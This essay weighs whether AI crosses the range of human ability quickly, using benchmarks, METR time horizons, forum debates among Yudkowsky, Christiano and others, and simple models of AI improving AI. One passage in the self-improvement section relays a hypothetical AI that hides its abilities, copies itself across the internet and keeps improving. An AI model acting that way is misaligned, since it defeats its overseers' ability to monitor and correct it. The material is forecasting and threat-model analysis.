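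If coding is only part of the work behind a release, a real gain in coding speed produces a smaller gain in releases. Suppose coding takes a third of that work and becomes 1.5 times as fast, while planning, testing and review take as long as before. The release then takes 2/3 + (1/3)/1.5 = 0.89 of the original time, so a 50% gain in coding speed allows only about 12% more releases.

Output counts, such as the number of software releases, are weak evidence of where a model falls within the range of human ability. Releases also depend on how many people use AI, what customers want and the other steps needed to ship a product. A model could match the best programmers while releases barely changed, and a mediocre model could raise output a good deal if everyone used it for routine code.

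### Why work lags behind tests

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho (2025) asks why nobody had automated most ten-minute tasks when the best model on METR's chart had a time horizon of an hour. People still write emails, for example, though most take less than an hour. Ho accepts that some people underuse AI but thinks three limits of the models matter more.

Ho's main reason is that METR measured software tasks, and horizons on other work can be many times longer or shorter. The same method applied to chess programs would have given AI a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s, so results from a single field can mislead. The Remote Labor Index supports Ho's point, because the same models that write working code for hours fail at short jobs such as transcribing music.

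Ho's next reason is reliability, since many real tasks need a success rate of 95% or more. The best model of early 2025 had a time horizon of one hour at a 50% success rate, but only about 15 minutes at 80% and, on a rough extrapolation, under a minute at 99%. A fair objection is that people fail too, and METR's paid testers completed only about half of the hour-long tasks. Ho replies that many of them gave up because they were bored, lacked expertise, or were paid in a way that rewarded moving on to another task, so their failures are weak evidence of how a professional who has to finish the job would do.

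Some of the unreliability is easy to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 had left black squares in more than half of the PDF files it produced for GDPval. After they told it to check the finished pages visually and gave it a few more tools, the squares disappeared and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Developers can make gains like this within weeks, without a new model.

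Missing context, Ho's third reason, is harder to remove. To answer an email about a possible job, a model would need to know what its user has discussed in person, what she wants from her career and how she writes to people she hardly knows. Much of this exists only in her memory. Giving a model access would mean recording a large part of her working life, which would raise privacy problems. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions for GDPval tasks so that models had to work out the context, the models did worse. The published scores come from full instructions, so they probably overstate how well models would do in an ordinary office.

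Context also explains why automating every one-second task would not automate the economy. In principle, anyone could cut a large job into one-second pieces, but each piece would depend on what happened in thousands of others. When the result was wrong, it would be hard to find the piece that caused the error.

Unclear goals cause a related problem. The Remote Labor Index first tried scoring each project against a checklist, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fail professional standards, particularly in design. Developers can train a model heavily on tasks with a definite right answer, but they have much less to train on when success depends on a client's taste.

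Slow adoption is the explanation most often given for the small economic effects of AI, and it has precedent, since electricity and computers took decades to change how most firms worked. It may explain part of the trial results. Hong and colleagues' participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. Yet participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Slow adoption can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because the models worked alone.

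The lag's importance to the fast-crossing argument depends on whether it is constant. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's paper on time horizons, commented on Ho's essay that he expected tasks closer to economic value to be harder by a constant factor, but performance on them to improve at a similar rate. If so, real work trails the tests by a fixed time. A factor of eight is three doublings, or about a year if the horizon doubles every four months. The person he was answering expected performance on real work to improve more slowly, and the OpenAI records that Naam analysed suggest the same, though they cover only a few months. In that case, the lag would grow as models improve, and models would spend longer in the human range at real work than any of the tests suggest.

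## Explanations of the slow pace and replies from defenders of fast crossing

Language models took years, not weeks, to go from looking comparable with weak human thinkers to rivalling the strongest ones. If the cause is lasting, such as a wide range of human ability, future AI should also take years. If the cause is specific to how people build language models, their pace may be weak evidence about the machine in the fast-crossing argument.

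### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the distance was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. He also noted that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject, probably his bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

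Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, roughly the time from GPT-3 to his comment. That is a small share of AI's history, but much longer than the weeks or hours in his earlier definition of "fast".

The later starting date is a better defence. If models reached the village idiot's level only with o1, in September 2024, the crossing had lasted about two years by autumn 2026 instead of six, though that is still about a hundred weeks. Another participant in the discussion that followed made a similar point. He suspected that in many professions AI working alone was not yet as good as the worst professionals, even where it was better at most of the individual tasks, though he thought it probably was as good in therapy and tutoring. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index support him. But a village idiot could not do those freelance jobs either, so failing at them doesn't put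 a model below the human range.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, started that discussion on the forum LessWrong. He had long considered the village-idiot claim the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI, and he complained that they had never publicly addressed it. Adam Scholl asked what evidence he meant, since Scholl had read the 2008 essay as a claim about how small human differences are compared with what is possible. Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy and had read it as a claim about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next. Yudkowsky then told him that Shlegeris had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky was admitting a mistake about the time from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", not about the space above Einstein.

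So he gave up the speed claim, at least for systems like today's, but kept the headroom claim. The word "apparently" also lets him say that language models only look like village idiots. One reader questioned whether even the comparison to village idiots was sensible, since a rising test score doesn't show that a program has the abilities that let humans change the world.

### How fast the forecasts were

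Participants also disagreed about how much Yudkowsky had claimed. One who had worked at his institute remembered him saying that AI would go from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. This participant thought that many predictions people in that circle made at the time only make sense on that assumption. Scott Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun.

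Others thought it was too soon to call the chart a mistake. One argued that the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that two systems based on them reached gold-medal level at the mathematical Olympiad about eight months later. In this view, the chart would hold up if models passed Einstein within another couple of years. Another would call the curve nearly vertical even if getting from the village idiot to Einstein took another slump in AI research, two major theoretical breakthroughs and ten more years.

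By that last standard, the record can't be evidence against the fast view, but the view loses most of its practical importance, because ten years would leave plenty of time to prepare.

A participant who reread part of the old debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano thought Christiano's forecasts looked mildly better. Christiano had expected larger revenue and investment before general AI, and smoother gains in programming. But Yudkowsky won the Olympiad bet, and his record is hard to grade because he mostly avoided confident predictions.

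### A wide human range

The simplest explanation is that people differ much more in ability than Yudkowsky assumed. One participant who held this view said that the similarity of human brains had never been evidence of a short crossing, and that he had missed this himself in 2022. AI Impacts' argument about harmful mutations supports his point about the similarity of brains, but not his view that the range of ability is wide, because it implies that differences between people tell us little about engineering effort in either direction.

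If the range of human ability is wide, AI should take a long time to cross it in each skill. This happened in chess and Go but not in most of the written tests, and much of the overall delay came from uneven progress across skills. The width of the range therefore probably explains part of the delay, and more of it in games with professional players than in exams.

One participant defended the original essay by observing that the leading language models of 2025 shared much the same architecture and training, with only tweaks separating a weaker one, such as Meta's Llama 4, from GPT-5. Yudkowsky had also described the gap between the village idiot and Einstein as engine tweaks. The comparison is apt, but it shows why small differences in design are weak evidence for a fast crossing. The tweaks that separate two nearly identical designs can take a lot of resources to find, and the resources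 needed determine how long a crossing takes.

### Learning by imitation

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, attributes the slow pace to how language models are trained. He argues that they reached a human-like level quickly because they learned to imitate human text. Developers could get data for imitating an ordinary person by collecting the internet, but data for imitating a brilliant one is very hard to make. He thinks progress past the ordinary level was much slower because of this difference in data quality, not because stupid and smart people are far apart. In his view, Yudkowsky's error was failing to foresee the quirks of imitation, which Ruthenis considers fairly minor. He still expects something close to the original chart once AI reaches general intelligence.

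Part of this is clearly right. Human-like performance comes from human data, so it isn't surprising that the first models performed near human level. The same kind of network trained on weather station readings would learn to predict the next reading with an accuracy unrelated to how well people do it.

Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, replied that the measures show no slowdown. METR's time horizons rose smoothly while developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining, and at least as fast afterwards. Ruthenis answered that his point was that a model goes from random numbers to roughly human ability within one training run, with no new ideas from anyone, whereas each later gain needs new research by people. In the old fast-takeoff scenario, a single training process took a system from nothing to far beyond human level. Greenblatt responded that performance rises roughly in proportion to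 the logarithm of computing power when developers use it well, both below and above human level.

A third person suggested that the two agreed about the growth rate but judged its suddenness over different time spans, months of training in one case and years of successive models in the other. This seems mostly right, but part of the dispute is factual, and the evidence on that part is mixed. On the Epoch index, models without reasoning training have improved less than half as fast as the frontier since September 2024, which supports Ruthenis's view that pretraining alone was no longer enough. Greenblatt is right that new methods made up the difference, so overall progress did not slow drastically.

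*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a forum essay from 2023, gives a more precise reason why imitation might make the next stage slow ("FOOM" is slang for an explosive takeoff). A large enough model can portray an average person perfectly, but its training text contains nothing by anyone with an IQ of 1,000, and very little by people above 160. The essay supposes, generously, that a model could extrapolate to agents with an IQ of about 240. Numbers that high hardly mean anything as test scores, but they let the argument proceed in steps:

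1. To go beyond 240, the agents must write new training text, at least as much as the whole internet.
2. A model 2.4 times as capable needs at least 2.4 times as much text, according to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which say that developers should enlarge a model and its training text together.
3. Each piece of text costs 2.4 times as much to produce, because the agents writing it are that much more expensive to run.
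4. The new text therefore costs 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8, times as much as producing the internet that way would have.

In general, making agents *k* times smarter multiplies the computation required by *k*². If computing power grows *k*-fold each generation, each generation takes *k* times as long as the one before. With *k* = 2 and a first generation of one year, the next three take two, four and eight years. In Alexander's FAQ, by contrast, the generations keep getting shorter.

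The conclusion depends on whether the ratio between one step and the next is above or below one, and the essay admits choosing a convenient figure for hardware growth to reach it. A later addition also makes an exception for fields such as mathematics and perhaps programming, where a computer can check answers quickly and cheaply, which lets models produce good training material for themselves. It predicts superhuman AI mathematicians long before equally good AI scientists, because scientific results take longer to verify.

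Events since 2023 fit the exception better than the main argument. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has produced much of the progress without another internet's worth of text, and models have improved fastest in the fields covered by the exception. It is still uncertain whether the rest of human thinking will follow, and automatically scored benchmarks do not settle this either.

### Knowledge in place of learning ability

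Another explanation, suggested by one participant in the 2025 discussion, is that a great deal of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence, and that language models rely on this. They have absorbed an enormous amount of knowledge, including procedures for solving problems, which hides the ways in which they aren't very smart. On this view, models move through the human range slowly because adding knowledge improves performance less than adding intelligence does, though a small change in a brain might still separate an idiot from a genius.

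He proposed measuring intelligence by how much data a learner needs to master a concept. If we count all of training, people need far less data than models do. The same holds in games, where a person's rating at chess or Go improves much more over a thousand games than a program's does.

Yudkowsky had said something similar years before his concession. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speeds, he described GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, and that they covered many subjects because training let them memorise shallow patterns from far more data than any animal encounters. He expected that a deeper kind of generality existed and that researchers could come across it before the shallow kind had changed the economy.

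Yudkowsky's evidence was human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain design but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. A few added genes opened up many skills at once, including some, such as nuclear engineering, that evolution had never selected for. Christiano's explanation was that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Language models are a fair test of this claim because developers did optimise them for usefulness, and their usefulness did rise fairly smoothly. They don't test Yudkowsky's claim, because he had already classed them as shallow.

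Critics disputed the distinction between intelligence and knowledge. One wrote that the last three years of progress had steadily added small pieces of evidence against a core problem-solving ability separate from particular knowledge. He pointed out that human infants differ from chimpanzees most clearly in how eagerly they copy others, that people transfer skills poorly to distant subjects, and that some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their field. He also thought the comparison over a thousand games was unfair. Researchers have had little reason to make game programs learn from little data, because a program can easily generate more by playing itself. Larger networks also learn from less data, and he roughly estimated that the networks in those programs are about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain.

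The ARC puzzles, which need almost no knowledge, are the most direct test so far of whether models' knowledge was making up for weak reasoning. For four years, results on them barely improved despite a ten-thousandfold increase in scale, which supports that idea. By September 2026, however, GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels, when it kept its own reasoning between moves. That is much closer to how people learn. A defender can still count the vast training beforehand, as the proposed measure requires, but the claim that models merely recall what they have read has become much harder to maintain.

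The possibility that a future system will learn differently from language models weakens the evidence from their slow progress but does not eliminate it. Suppose someone gives even odds to fast and slow crossing. If general AI will resemble language models, let the record of slow progress have a 90% chance under the slow view and a 10% chance under the fast one. Seeing it would raise her confidence in the slow view from 50% to 90%. If general AI won't resemble them, let the record have a 50% chance under either view. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the average chances are 70% and 30%, and her confidence rises to 70%. The figures are invented, but she could ignore the record entirely only if she were certain that general AI won't resemble language models.

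### Progress bought with computing power

If Greenblatt is right that performance is proportional to the logarithm of computing power, every tenfold increase produces about the same gain. The date at which models cross the human range then depends on how quickly companies buy more chips and run larger training jobs.

The ten-thousandfold scale-up between 2020 and early 2024 is four tenfold increases in under four years, or a little more than one a year. If each tenfold increase added 15 points on the Epoch index, and the human range on some skill were 30 points wide, models would cross that range in two years at one tenfold increase a year. If investors lost interest and the next increases took two years each, the crossing would take four years. The range is equally wide in both cases, so calendar time alone is weak evidence of how far apart a weak and a strong thinker are.

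The critics of fast crossing have a stronger case while progress depends on hardware. To cross the same range in four weeks, developers would need a hundred times as much computing power in that time, and nobody can build chip factories and power stations that fast. Alexander's idea of moving a program overnight to a machine two hundred times as large depended on spare capacity, and companies that already train on most of the computing power they can afford have far less of it.

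The defenders' case is stronger if better methods can replace hardware. Within a few years of GPT-4, developers could train a model of the same quality with far fewer resources. One participant in the discussion thought that the chips, energy and code behind the best models of 2025 would already be enough to train and run a superintelligence, using only insights that ordinary human engineers could find. He thought Yudkowsky's 2008 picture led to the right prediction on this point, and that charts of scaling and time horizons led to the wrong one. Nobody has tested his claim. If it is true, the pace of progress since 2020 depended on how quickly people found good methods, and a faster researcher could have sped it up.

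### Whether takeoff has begun

Scholl objected on different grounds, arguing that the takeoff debate concerned AI much more advanced than anything that existed in 2025, so language models couldn't yet show whether takeoff would be slow. He used Christiano's definition, under which takeoff is slow if a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles comes before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Scholl saw no such doubling, nor any discernible effect of AI on world output.

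Output that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years requires average growth of about 9% a year, and doubling in four requires about 19%. The world economy has grown far more slowly than either rate. By this definition, the slow takeoff that Christiano predicted has not begun, and the years language models spent in the human range are not part of it.

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff differs from the older one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, as quoted by AI Impacts, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, so a crossing of five or six years would be moderate. His categories describe how long AI takes to become overwhelmingly powerful, while Christiano's test measures how much economic warning comes first. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano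 says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful general AI arrives. He expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then.

A forum post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, objects that AI could improve gradually and still barely affect output until it was close to transforming everything. A reply works out when this would happen, assuming that AI can replace people completely, so that total output is the sum of AI and human output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output *a* grows *g*-fold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), or *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). The table applies this formula to several growth rates.

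| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 2.9 times |
| 3 times | 1 | 2.0 times |
| 5 times | 0.33 | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 0.125 | 1.1 times |

If AI output triples every year, total output nearly doubles over the four years before it first doubles in a single year, and any growth in human output completes the earlier doubling. If AI output grows tenfold a year, total output rises only about 12% over those four years. Takeoff can therefore be fast by Christiano's definition even when AI improves smoothly for years.

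Yudkowsky expects the economy to give little warning for other reasons as well. In his debate with Christiano, he said that growth would stay near its usual rate until the world suddenly ended. Regulation and slow institutions hold output on its trend, so using AI to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when design is no longer the slow step. He also denied that smooth technical progress implies smooth effects. He said that the first nuclear reactor had a nearly critical predecessor only an hour earlier, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not machines that flew 80% slower.

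One person told Scholl that takeoff had already started under conditions nobody had modelled, since programs that were not fully general were already speeding up work in programming and mathematics. The reply was that Christiano would then have to call the takeoff fast, because the world was clearly not yet transformed. Some forecasters think economic output is the wrong measure, since people could lose control of AI before the economy sped up at all.

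Scholl's objection seems right about Christiano's forecast, which remains untested, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's. His 2008 essay was about the distance in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein, not world output, and he has accepted that models spent longer between those two points than he expected.

### AI that improves AI

The strongest reply is that the fast forecasts never depended on steady progress by human researchers. The 2008 essay, as reproduced on Read the Sequences, opens with Yudkowsky's lectures on the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own design. In the 2021 debate he described how a company might use one generation of AI to help build the next, which turns out to be much better at building AI and rebuilds itself. In this scenario, excited staff give it ten times the computing power, and the resulting system hides its abilities, copies itself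 elsewhere on the internet and keeps improving. He stressed that this was one possible route and that his view did not rest on its details.

The case for fast crossing rests partly on speed of thought. Human neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and Yudkowsky once argued that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. METR has found that today's models are usually only several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

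A simple model shows what the loop requires. Suppose that every 15-point gain on the index makes AI research *r* times as fast and the next 15-point gain *h* times as hard to find. The next gain then takes *h*/*r* times as long as the last. Starting from a gain that takes a year:

| Speed-up per gain (*r*) | Added difficulty per gain (*h*) | Time for successive gains, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 12, 16, 21, 28 |
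| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |

In the last row, all later gains fit into four years, however many there are. Models take 21 months to cross a human range 30 points wide if they enter it when the loop starts, and under four months if they enter it six gains later. Language models entered the human range on recall and exams while people still did nearly all the research, so the loop can't have shortened those crossings. It could still shorten the crossings for skills that have lagged behind.

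Research also includes steps that smarter AI doesn't speed up much, such as waiting for a large training run. If these steps make up a quarter of the work, AI can make research at most four times as fast, and a two-year crossing would still take at least six months. Cutting it to four weeks requires research 26 times as fast, which is possible only if these steps make up less than 4% of the work.

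*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* raises a related doubt from history, suggesting that human technology seems to have advanced faster and faster mostly because there were more and more people to invent things. The number of human lives between major advances may have stayed roughly constant. A company with enough computing power to run millions of copies of a capable model could repeat the effect of a growing population.

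The most direct evidence from 2026 is METR's finding of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, most of it due to AI assistance. If AI nearly doubled the pace of research at a leading company, that is the beginning of what Yudkowsky described. But a crossing in weeks requires a much larger speed-up. A constant factor of 1.9 would shorten a two-year crossing to about a year. The loop explodes only if the factor keeps growing faster than the remaining problems get harder, which a single measurement can't show.

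Other measures give the fast view less support. The Epoch index shows no such acceleration at the frontier since GPT-5. Both findings can be true, since one company can speed up while catching up with a rival, without moving the frontier any faster. The OpenAI records that Naam analysed and METR's May survey of programmers also suggest smaller gains in real work.

The self-improvement reply therefore has some evidence for the first time, but that evidence does not show that AI progress is self-reinforcing. To distinguish a one-off doubling from the start of a runaway process, METR would need to repeat its measurement on later generations of models, using the same tests and accounting for growth in computing power. A further speed-up at the same level of spending would be hard to explain unless AI were improving AI faster than the work was getting harder.
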